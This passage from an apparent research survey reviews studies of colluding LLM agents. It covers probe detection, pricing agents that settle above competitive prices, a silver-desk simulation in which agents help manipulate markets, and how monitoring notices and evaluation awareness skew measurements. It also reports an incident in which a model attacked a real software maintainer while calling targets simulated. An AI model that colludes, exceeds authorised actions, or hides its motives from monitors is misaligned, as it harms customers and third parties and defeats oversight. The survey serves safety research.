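They interpret the probes as mostly detecting an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, wherever the goal came from, with the decision to act on it making up a smaller part of the signal. One further experiment fits this interpretation. When they erased the probe's target pattern from the colluders' internal activity, collusion succeeded in 26% of episodes instead of 41%. Erasing a random pattern had no such effect. Adding the target pattern to refusers' activity didn't make them collude, so the pattern appears to help with collusion without being enough to cause it.

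### Objections to the refusal test

Mohsin and Rahman raise the main objections themselves. The refusers' prompts contained an extra note, so the perfect score of their own probe could mean only that it had learned to detect the note. Mohsin and Rahman therefore deleted the private text, which removed both the note and the brief. But the deletion gives the probe a kind of input absent from its training, which alone might have lowered its score. They reply that the decision probe still scored 0.73 after the same deletion, so the deletion doesn't destroy all the information. This reply is weaker if joining is defined by votes alone, because the score is then 0.62.

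The finding about the published probe is more reliable. Its training data had no refusers, so it couldn't have learned to detect the note, and its score of 0.46 comes from the full text. The deletion also doesn't affect the finding that 59% of idle colluders triggered an alarm. Together, these results are good evidence that the probes respond strongly to the brief, even if the exact size of the fall from 1.00 to 0.61 is uncertain.

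Some of the labels are doubtful too. The automatic audit found that in 24% of the refusal episodes, at least some of the agents' behaviour favoured the target, mostly in private messages. Nobody checked those episodes by hand. One person wrote all the scenarios and wordings, and the experiments used fairly small open models.

The largest gap concerns collusion that nobody requested or trained. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on released episodes from another study, in which agents had begun to collude without being told to. The probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier based on the words in the messages scored 0.89, because the agents, whose prompts hadn't told them to hide the collusion, discussed it openly.

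## How goals and requests are worded

A prompt suggests wrongdoing openly when it tells agents to collude, or when it describes a tool as secret and unfair, as one of Zeng and Rudzicz's prompts did. Wording that mentions neither secrecy nor collusion can also change an agent's behaviour, by changing what the agent takes its task to be. The best-studied examples come from pricing. They are hard to dismiss as artefacts of the experiment, because anyone who uses a pricing agent has to describe its goal somehow.

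### Two ways of asking for profit

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents run competing firms for 300 periods. Each period, both agents set a price, then saw the rival's price and their own sales and profit. They did not know how demand worked, could communicate only through their prices, and had no information about whether the rival was a person or a program.

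Every agent's prompt began with the same text, which made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One version, here called the profit prompt, then repeated that goal and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other, here called the sales prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments, said that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and advised the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident. Neither version mentioned cooperating with the rival or avoiding price wars.

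To interpret the prices, we need two benchmarks. Each unit costs 1 to make, and firm *i* sells

*qᵢ* = 100 × exp((2 − *pᵢ*)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1],

where the final 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. The competitive benchmark is the price at which neither firm could earn more that period by changing its own price alone. Here it is 1.47, and each firm earns 22.3 per period. The monopoly benchmark is the price a single owner of both firms would set. It is 1.92, and each firm earns 33.8.

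Over the last 50 periods, both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. The sales prompt averaged 1.69, a little under halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The profit prompt produced substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to the maximum. The difference in price is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001, with 21 runs per prompt).

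Fish and colleagues call this algorithmic collusion, which they define broadly as algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. Customers pay more as a result, but the behavior doesn't clearly meet the stricter definition of collusion as hidden or forbidden cooperation, because the agents made no agreement and concealed nothing.

The sales prompt includes a fact that the profit prompt leaves out, so the difference could arise because only some agents knew that fact. To check this, Fish and colleagues gave each prompt to fresh agents with no market history and asked whether pricing lower than a competitor typically leads to more sales. All 20 answers were "Yes" for both prompts. The agents with the profit prompt therefore knew the fact, and the sales prompt probably made them give it more weight. However, the question is leading, and agreeing with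 a statement is easier than remembering it while choosing a price.

The two prompts also differ in several phrases at once, and the main experiment had no version without either ending, so it can't show which phrase raised or lowered prices. Fish and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in an auction, where two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both and the winner paid its own bid. The prompts differed only in one clause, which said either that lower bids mean lower payments or that higher bids are more likely to win. Both facts are obvious from the rules. With the first clause, agents often bid well below the item's value and earned an average of 11.5% of that value. With the second, they bid roughly the full value and earned 0.6%. The difference is large, although there were only 12 runs per clause.

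Another experiment suggests how emphasis affects prices. Fish and colleagues rewound the pricing runs to an early period and replaced the plan an agent had written for itself to read in the next period. Replacing it with a sentence about avoiding price wars raised prices by 0.058 under the sales prompt but only 0.020 under the profit prompt. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.050 under the profit prompt and 0.025 under the sales prompt. Agents responded less to a sentence when their prompt already pushed them in that direction. The researchers also erased the agents' other notes, so these figures don't measure the effect of the sentence alone.

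### The same prompts on newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt on GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, both still well above the competitive level two years after the original experiment. They didn't run the sales prompt on this model, so the effect of the wording on it is unknown.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, 21 times each. Prices ended above the competitive price in 76% of the profit-prompt runs and 29% of the sales-prompt runs. The average price under the sales prompt was below the competitive price, so a researcher who tested only that prompt would have concluded that DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't collude.

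Garra then tried three ways of lowering prices. The results use an index,

Δ = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price),

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Change to the market | Δ, profit prompt | Δ, sales prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 0.74 |
| A warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
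| A deduction from profit for sustained overpricing | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| A third seller that sets random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0.20 |

The deduction grew with a firm's accumulated overcharging and with current prices. The agents saw only their reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had worked out why it was lower. The deduction still brought prices under the profit prompt close to the competitive level, so these agents did respond to incentives. The third seller lowered prices further, but it also took customers from both firms.

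With any of the three changes, the difference between the prompts was no longer statistically significant. But each condition had only seven runs per prompt, so a real difference of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily have gone undetected.

### Profit now or later

A prompt can also specify how much the future matters. Fish and colleagues added a phrase to the sales prompt saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, because an impatient firm cares less about the price war that might follow a price cut. But the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 under the original prompt, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents think about it more.

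Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found a large effect from a similar change. They gave agents based on a version of DeepSeek-R1 a discount factor *δ*, the value of a unit of profit next period relative to one now. Pairs with a *δ* of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive level. Pairs with a *δ* of 0, which gives future profit no weight, settled at 1.47. Mixed pairs averaged 1.62.

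The two results are easier to reconcile with some arithmetic. Both studies use the demand formula above, apart from its scale. Suppose both firms charge 1.80, and any price cut leads to competitive pricing for ever after. At 1.80, each firm earns 32.7 per period. A firm that undercuts does best at a price of about 1.61, where it earns 36.4 once and then 22.3 in every later period. Keeping the high price is worthwhile if

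32.7/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 36.4 + 22.3*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (36.4 − 32.7)/(36.4 − 22.3), or about 0.26.

An agent prefers earlier profit whenever its *δ* is below 1. With a *δ* of 0.9, it would follow the instruction and still have good reason to keep its price high. The added phrase barely changed the agents' incentives, so the unchanged price is not evidence that they ignored those incentives. A *δ* of 0 changes the goal, and even an agent that took every word literally would respond to it.

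Incentives don't fully explain the prices in these experiments, however. When Keppo and colleagues repeated them with GPT-5-mini, pairs that cared only about the current period charged 1.05, barely above cost. By the demand formula, a firm's best price is never below 1.25, whatever its rival charges, so these agents gave up profit even in the short run. Patient pairs charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated each horizon as an instruction about how aggressive to be, and to have priced too low in one case and too high in the other. An instruction not to collude lowered the patient pairs' price from 2.31 to 1.04, again below the profit-maximising range. Each of these conditions had only five runs.

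### What an operator would write

Fish and colleagues argue that merchants could use prompts like theirs in good faith. They seem right, since telling an agent not to undermine profitability is ordinary business advice. The phrase may well work as an implied instruction not to cut prices, but it would do the same in a real shop. Still, one prompt can't reveal a model's general tendency to collude when a change of emphasis in the prompt can account for much of the result.

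More cautious-sounding language does not necessarily reduce collusion. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two firms run by Google's Gemini decide how much to make of two products. When the prompt used phrases such as "dominate the market" and "aggressive tactics", the firms took five rounds to specialise partially. When it stressed efficiency, each firm took over one product within two rounds, so they no longer competed. Jain and Kiran point out that a company would be more likely to ask for efficiency than for collusion. The experiment is only illustrative, with ten rounds per wording, and outperforming a rival is a different goal from making a profit.

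Operators may also end up with such wording through trial and error. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic procedure revised pricing agents' instructions over three rounds. The agents' prices became more stable, their profits moved closer to the monopoly level, and this behaviour carried over to markets they hadn't seen.

But trial and error could also lead away from high prices. When Fish and colleagues put an agent with the profit prompt against one with the sales prompt, the agent with the profit prompt charged more but earned less. A firm whose rival used the profit prompt would therefore have a reason to choose the sales prompt.

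Besides writing the prompt, an operator chooses how often agents revise their pricing and what information they see, and these choices can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high if they set a price every period and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who read only the prompts could easily miss this difference.

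### The silver desk

In Margolin's silver-trading simulation, the bank UBS repeatedly asks Gemma 3 12B to help move the price. Margolin wrote five versions of each of UBS's 58 messages. The neutral versions closely follow messages from the real lawsuit, and the other four add invented text. The table shows what those four add to the first request, which was to help push silver down.

| Version | Added to the first request | Went along | 95% interval | Agreed in chat on days without trading |
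|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 5% | 0–10% | 20% |
| Loss | Both banks are "underwater" if the price stays up | 25% | 15–33% | 80% |
| Gain | Both banks come out ahead if the price falls | 10% | 2–18% | 13% |
| Blame | The loss message, and UBS needs this agent to change it | 33% | 25–43% | 69% |
| Credit | The gain message, and this agent's weight will make it happen | 18% | 10–27% | 28% |

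"Went along" means that the agent traded in the direction UBS asked for, which doesn't prove that it meant to help. What the agent said often didn't match how it traded. Across the six requests to move the price, agents with the blame version agreed in words 12% of the time but traded in the requested direction 33% of the time.

Each version had only ten episodes. Margolin estimates that this was enough to detect a difference of about 25 percentage points between two versions. Blame exceeded the neutral rate by 28 points and loss by 20, and both differences remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. The correction raises the p-value for credit from 0.046 to about 0.09, so that result is only suggestive. Gain may have had a modest effect or none. The intervals for loss and blame overlap too much to say which works better.

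The 60 requests per version are less informative than they might seem. In the four framed versions, the agent complied 52 times, and 48 of those were at the first two requests. UBS always made its requests in the same order, so the effect of the framing may have faded or the later requests may have been easier to refuse.

A change in incentives seems unlikely to explain the effect. In one episode with the blame version, the market update sent with the first request showed that the agent held no silver and had made no profit or loss that day. So UBS's claim that both banks were underwater was false, at least for the agent's trading that day.

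The framing also doesn't seem to have made the experiment's purpose more obvious. Margolin returned to the saved moments before each decision and asked the agent whether UBS's request was market manipulation. The probability of "Yes" fell from 27% with a neutral request to between 12% and 15% with a framed one. Recognising the real case is an unlikely explanation too, since the agent never mentioned the lawsuit in more than 120,000 replies.

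Pressure from the agent's own management made it trade more but did not make it reliably more willing to help UBS manipulate the market. When management sent memos reporting large losses or profits, the agent traded 10 to 19 times as much before UBS's first message of the day as it did with a neutral memo. After the memo about losses, it refused all 30 of UBS's neutrally worded requests. But it agreed to 17% of requests after the memo about profits, compared with 3% after the neutral one, and there were only five episodes per memo, so a moderate effect is still possible.

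Margolin also ran UBS's five versions on a second model, Ministral 3 14B, with five episodes each. It went along with 27% of neutral requests and between 13% and 33% of framed ones, and none of the differences was significant. In the neutral version, the model went along 83% of the time in one episode, 50% in another, and never in the other three. The 27% therefore has a standard error of about 17 points, so the test could have missed even an effect as large as the one in Gemma.

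If the effect is real, it isn't useful to call it an artefact, because a dishonest trader could easily write such lines and the agent's operator couldn't remove them in advance. The trader could also try several versions and keep the one that worked, so the highest rate may be a better guide to the risk than the average. When a second bank endorsed UBS's requests in the same style, the rate for the credit version rose from 18% to 40%, though the increases for the other versions weren't significant.

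### Pressure from the chief executive

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied pressure from an employer in a market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. For 30 rounds, buyers bid for lots of metal and sellers named their prices. When a bid met or exceeded an asking price, a trade took place at the midpoint between the two. Each lot cost sellers 80 and was worth 100 to buyers, so the researchers used 90 as the competitive price. The sellers, all copies of GPT-4.1 in this part of the study, could message each other once per round.

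In some sessions, the sellers' prompts ended with a message in which their chief executive said that buyers needed the metal, stock was limited, a scoring system tracked each seller's average trade price, and the company would decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy margins. The average trade price rose from 90.5 to 96.3. Another model rated the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination and gave high scores from the start.

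The message doesn't mention other sellers, but it changes the goal. The rest of the prompt asks for maximum total profit, which depends on the number of trades as well as the price. A seller judged on its average price should hold out for more even if it trades less often, whether or not the others do the same. The sellers seem to have done this, since the reported prices and profits imply roughly 43 trades per session without the message and 23 with it. Average profit fell from 451 to 378, although the uncertainty about profit is large. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may just have been reluctant to lower their prices. Sending the same message to sellers that can't communicate would test this. If prices rose just as much, coordination through messages between sellers would not be needed to explain the increase.

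The pressure also outweighed a threat of punishment. In other sessions, the prompt included a warning that an overseer was monitoring the sellers' messages and that colluding sellers would lose their licences. A model read the messages, and if it found clear collusion, it restricted all the sellers to very short ones. The average price was 86.2 with this oversight alone and 96.2 when the chief executive's message was added, almost the same as with that message alone.

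Real companies set targets for average price, and an agent given one might keep prices high without intending to collude. An ordinary business prompt seems less likely to include a threat to decommission the agent. The study always used the target and the threat together, so it can't show how much of the increase would remain without the threat.

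## Believing one is watched, tested or in a simulation

The overseer in that metal market did read the sellers' messages, so the warning about it partly described their actual situation. Agents can also form beliefs about things beyond the facts of the scenario, such as whether it is a test or whether any of it is real.

An agent may believe that someone in the scenario, such as a regulator, is watching it. It may also believe that the scenario is a test of its behaviour (evaluation awareness), or that the people and systems it deals with aren't real (simulation awareness). It can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, a model that thinks it is solving a practice exercise may treat everyone it meets as invented without suspecting that the exercise is testing its conduct.

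A monitoring notice that makes discovery seem more likely should reduce collusion by a strategic agent, but only if the agent expects to be worse off if caught. A notice can also increase collusion, because mentioning collusion may give the agent the idea or suggest that there is something to hide.

An agent that suspects a test may behave well for show, making the measured rate of collusion too low. An agent that thinks nothing is real may collude because it believes nobody can be hurt, which would make the rate too high. These are only tendencies. Abdelnabi and Salem found that some reasoning models comply more readily with harmful requests when they detect a test.

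The two errors can cancel out. Let *r* be the rate of collusion among agents that suspect nothing. If a share *t* of episodes involves agents that suspect a test, a share *s* involves agents that suspect a simulation, and no episode involves both, then

measured rate = *r* + *t*(*rₜ* − *r*) + *s*(*rₛ* − *r*),

where *rₜ* and *rₛ* are the rates in those two groups. If *r* is 30%, *t* is 20% with an *rₜ* of 5%, and *s* is 15% with an *rₛ* of 60%, the errors are −5 and +4.5 percentage points. The measured rate is 29.5%, which is almost exactly right, although agents held one of these beliefs in more than a third of the episodes. If a new model then became better at spotting tests and nothing else changed, the rate would fall and the model would look safer.

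Discarding the episodes in which agents are suspicious may not solve the problem, because the scenarios that make them suspicious may also be the ones that make collusion most tempting. The remaining episodes would then not be a fair sample.

### Telling pricing agents that the government is watching

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested monitoring notices in a pricing game with the same demand formula that Fish and colleagues used. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, set prices for 300 periods, with 20 runs per prompt. In one prompt, the researchers asked the agent to maximise long-run profit. In a second, they added that it often pays to cooperate with the competitor and raise prices together, and in a third they ordered the agent to collude. They added a sentence to each prompt stating that the government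 was monitoring the agent's behaviour, its thoughts, or both, to make sure it was not colluding.

The results use a profit-based index that is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. The ± figures give 95% intervals.

| Prompt | No notice | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 ± 0.14 | 0.28 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.23 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
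| Hint that cooperation pays | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.37 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.32 ± 0.19 |
| Order to collude | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.20 | 0.59 ± 0.16 |

The researchers conclude that the notices generally reduced collusion, but only marginally. The index fell in seven of the nine comparisons, and the average change across the nine was about −0.01. None of the decreases is clearly larger than chance would produce.

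When the prompt hinted that cooperation is beneficial, telling agents that the government was monitoring their thoughts nearly doubled the index, from 0.32 to 0.62. This was the only clear change. A rough calculation from the intervals gives a p-value of about 0.002, or 0.02 after correcting for nine comparisons, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The cause of the increase is less clear. When another copy of the model rated the agents' reasoning for signs of collusion on a scale of 1 to 10, the average score barely changed, from 3.82 to 3.86. The reasoning might have looked more innocent if the notice had made the agents hide their intentions. The notice might instead have worked as a hint, since it mentioned collusion to agents that the prompt had already encouraged to cooperate. But the notice about both thoughts and behaviour also mentioned collusion, and the index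 under it was 0.32. Perhaps the hint encouraged collusion and the monitoring of behaviour discouraged it by about the same amount. This explanation fits all four results for that prompt, but the researchers didn't test it, and the notice about thoughts made no difference when the prompt asked only for profit.

Each notice combined an observer, an implied rule against collusion and the word "colluding". To separate their effects, one version could say that the government is monitoring prices to compile statistics, which includes an observer but no rule. Another could forbid collusion without mentioning an observer. A placebo sentence of similar length would also be useful, because the small model responds erratically to added text. When its prompt told it to avoid collusion, its average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price, although its profits fell. Under the same instruction,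 GPT-5.4's price fell from 1.55 to the competitive level of 1.47. The results for the notices come from the small model, so they are weak evidence about how more capable agents would respond.

The notices also didn't mention a penalty, so an agent that took them literally had little reason to expect one. The researchers then had another copy of the model actually fine the firms. With two firms, the index fell from 0.44 to 0.39 under the profit prompt and rose from 0.32 to 0.47 under the prompt with the hint. But the researchers had told that copy to keep the fines as small as possible, and the fines took only 4% to 5% of profits. The experiment provides little evidence about how agents would respond to a serious penalty.

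Warnings had larger effects in some of the experiments described earlier. Garra's warning more than halved DeepSeek-V3.1's price index under the profit prompt, and GPT-4 declined to leak insider information when told that the overseer could see everything. Neither result shows that the model feared getting caught, because a warning also reveals what the operator disapproves of, and a compliant model might stop for that reason alone.

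Monitoring could also change how agents collude without making them collude less, which matters for detectors. Rose and colleagues describe three things that agents aware of a monitor might try to do: avoid detection, succeed at their task despite the risk of detection, or do as much harm as possible to the operator. For agents trying to avoid detection, they suggest choosing the test *T* that does best in the worst case, by solving

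min over *T*, max over *P* of [*c*₀ × (false-alarm rate) + *c*₁ × (miss rate)],

where *P* covers the ways the colluding agents could behave, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the costs of the two errors. However, the main tests of their detectors assume that agents do not respond to monitoring at all. They examined evaluation awareness only in a small experiment and left more comprehensive ones to future work. There isn't much room for performance to fall. In unfamiliar scenarios, their best detector for Llama 3.1 70B caught only 38% of colluding runs when they set it to allow 1% false alarms.

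### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Researchers can look for suspicion in what a model writes during the task, or they can ask the model about it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did both with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which are all now about a year old. With GPT-5, they only looked at what it wrote. Each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers used a tool called Petri to have another model simulate the people and computer systems it dealt with.

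The researchers use the term "unprompted awareness" for suspicion that a model voices without being asked. They had another model scan the transcripts for any mention of a test, then checked the flagged transcripts by hand. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on and 26.5% with it off. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning, and it wrote little else while using its tools, so its score of zero is almost no evidence of what it suspected.

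Mentioning a possible test doesn't prove that a model believes it is in one. Models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. The measured rate of suspicion also depends on how researchers count it. The model running the simulation could rewind a conversation and try again, and often did so when the tested model voiced suspicion. Counting only the final version of each conversation would miss suspicion in the abandoned versions, so Souly and colleagues counted in several ways.

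Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test measures its prompted awareness, which is its ability to tell tests from real use when someone raises the question. In a pairwise comparison, the model reads two transcripts and says which is more likely to come from a test. In post-hoc questioning, researchers load one transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just finished the task, and ask whether it was a test.

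To find out what gave the tests away, the researchers compared three sets of transcripts:

- The first came from the institute's own everyday use of Claude Code, a coding assistant.
- For the second, they summarised those everyday tasks and ran them again in the simulated environment.
- The third came from the sabotage scenarios, in the same simulated environment.

The first two sets involve similar tasks in different environments, so telling them apart requires noticing something unrealistic about the simulation. The simulation had become fairly convincing, and the models performed near chance. The best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at distinguishing the sabotage scenarios from real use, apparently because of the tasks themselves. Their explanations often noted that the situations were sensitive and high-stakes.

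Souly and colleagues argue that this second kind of suspicion may be unavoidable, and that it does less harm if models will face the same tasks in real use. A model that suspects a test whenever someone asks it to retrain its successor would also suspect one in a real laboratory, so its behaviour in the test would still be informative. Whether this helps a collusion study depends on the scenario. Pricing agents that can message rivals may soon be common, but committee members with a secret brief, a private channel and an announced overseer probably won't be. A model that finds the committee arrangement suspicious in a test may never encounter it in real use.

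The same three-way comparison would work for collusion. Researchers could take records from a real agent pipeline, rerun its tasks in simulation, and then add an opportunity to collude. If the agents suspected a test only in the last version, the opportunity would be the cue, and making the documents or tools more realistic wouldn't remove that cue.

Souly and colleagues found no instances of sabotage. They warn that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will notice. A collusion study that finds no collusion has the same weakness.

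### Attacking people while calling them simulated

In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person who maintained an unrelated software project. It referred to its targets as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model attacked because it believed the target was simulated. The investigation shows how hard it is to establish what such a belief does, but it contains no direct evidence about collusion because it concerns agents working alone.

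During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added 0 to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then resumed the task in a simulation without internet access, running each model 225 times. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

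After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that continuing would harm a real person and was not allowed. Even with all 16 additions, though, it continued the attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Evidence that the maintainer was real changed what Mythos 5 said when asked but did not reduce its attacks, so the belief that the maintainer was simulated was probably not their main cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested. For example, it sometimes argued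 that the maintainer must be part of the test because a responsible test would never target a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the test.

However, the models' answers to direct questions may not match what they believed during the task. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The result depended on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

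The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. The comparison is meant to test whether a model attacks someone it has reason to think is real. A model that notices the responses are fabricated may attack because it has correctly concluded that its target isn't real.

In a second experiment, eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, attempted cybersecurity challenges in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to carry an unauthorised attack through to its final stage in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and each of the other four in at most 1%. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models in less than 10%.

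Its 32% may therefore overestimate how often it would attack a real network. It stated that the responses were fabricated in 89% of runs, and the two percentages alone are consistent with attacks in none or all of the other 11%. The attacks still went beyond what its instructions allowed, whether or not the targets were real.

The low rates are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct rather than its skill, in only 2% of runs. More recent Anthropic models raised it much more often. Among them, Mythos 5.1 attempted the final stage in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether these models are better aligned or just better at recognising such tests. A rate of zero doesn't always mean restraint, either. GPT-5.5 never attempted the final stage, but in its reasoning it mainly cited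 practical obstacles rather than the harm it would do.

The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. Their best argument is that Mythos 5 said this about real people during the incident. They also cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. This evidence supports counting such behaviour as a failure, but tests could still make it look far more common than it is, because the belief appears in 89% of test runs and under 1% of real ones.

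The same reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a separate incident that Anthropic analysed, its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. If two agents agreed to fix prices because "this is only an exercise", a monitor that accepted the explanation could miss real collusion.

### What silence in the reasoning can hide

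Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified one in 45% of its answers when the investigators asked afterwards what the scenario was for. The true rate of awareness during the task could be close to either figure. The question may have given the model the idea, as Summerfield and colleagues warned, or the model may have suspected a test during the task without writing it down.

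The second possibility is realistic, because models' reasoning often doesn't mention everything that influenced their answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers then swapped the two sides. A model that ignored the bet would give similar estimates both times, but most models' estimates shifted towards the side that benefited the good cause.

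In one example, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly insisting that its answer was honest. The researchers saw only a summary of its reasoning, as is usual for proprietary models. Some Qwen models openly discussed choosing a number that would help the good cause, so the lack of a stated motive is more informative for some models than for others. The experiment concerned values, but a model's suspicion that it is being tested could also influence its behaviour without being stated.

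The research on pricing agents provides more direct evidence that a model can collude without its reasoning showing it. The researchers adjusted the small DeepSeek model's internal activity, which raised its profit index from 0.01, almost perfectly competitive, to 0.78. When another copy of the model read its reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion, the average estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. Seven different models used as judges also failed to track the change. The researchers warn that an agent could recognise a certification test, price competitively until it was over, and likewise show no sign of this in its reasoning.

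Betley and colleagues detected the influence on their models by changing the suspected cause and comparing the answers, which also works when the models' reasoning does not mention that cause. A collusion study could do the same with evidence of testing, using an obviously fabricated document in one version of a scenario and a realistic document with the same information in another. If the agents colluded less in the first version, suspicion would be a plausible cause even if none of them had mentioned a test. Equal rates would not prove that the agents were unaware, because they might have suspected a test in both versions or noticed it without changing their behaviour.

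*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* suggests examining a model's internal activity for signs that it regards the situation as a test, then pushing that activity in the opposite direction. This does not rely on what the model writes, but the detector would need training examples in which researchers knew what the model believed. Like detectors of collusion, it might detect the wording of a prompt instead of the model's belief.

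### How suspicion could spread through a group

In a group, an agent can also learn of a suspicion from someone else. Suppose that each member of a four-agent committee has a 17% chance of saying that the scenario looks like a test, about the rate at which the early Opus 4.5 mentioned one. If the members were independent, at least one would say so in

1 − (1 − 0.17)⁴ ≈ 53%

of episodes. If the message persuaded the others, a modest rate of individual suspicion would affect more than half of the group's decisions.

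The real figure would probably be lower. Copies of the same model reading similar prompts will tend to notice the same cues, so their suspicions will cluster in the same episodes. An agent may also keep a suspicion in its private reasoning, or the others may dismiss it. But a group discussion lasts several rounds, and each round gives its members another chance to raise the subject.

An agent that tells the others "this looks like a test" might stop a group that was about to collude, while one that says "none of this is real" might win over a member that had refused. Either message is a new cue that the experimenter did not write and that appears in only some episodes. It also makes the members' behaviour less independent, which is a further reason to count each episode, rather than each agent, as one observation.

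The Mythos 5 investigation offers a limited parallel. The model's original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so it carried a mistaken belief into the next stage of the work. In an agent pipeline, a summary or handover note could pass the same mistake to a different agent, which might have less information to correct it. The investigators replaced these words with neutral ones before their experiments, and Mythos 5 still attacked, so the inherited wording was not necessary for the behaviour.

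Researchers could test whether suspicion spreads by saving a committee episode just before the private discussion and adding one sentence to a member's message. The sentence could say that the scenario looks like a test, that the people in it seem invented, or, as a placebo, that the meeting is running late. Running each version many times from that point would show whether the other members repeated the suspicion and whether they colluded more or less. To separate the effect of the message from suspicions the others already had, researchers could also ask fresh copies of the model about each member's view of the episode just before the sentence appeared.

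## Collusion in tasks that do not suggest it

Most of the prompts described so far contain a cue that a reader could take for the start of a conspiracy, such as a secret brief or a rival bank asking for help with the price. If agents need such cues to collude, they should follow the rules in tasks without them.

### Reviewing each other's work

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduces a task that does not suggest collusion. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the task, its prompts and the published runs, and describes all three in detail.

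Two copies of a model, called Alice and Bob, work through ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent solves its own problem, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug. They then exchange five rounds of short messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's answer. An agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete work log. Logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages can carry only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and an agent that follows the rule must reject.

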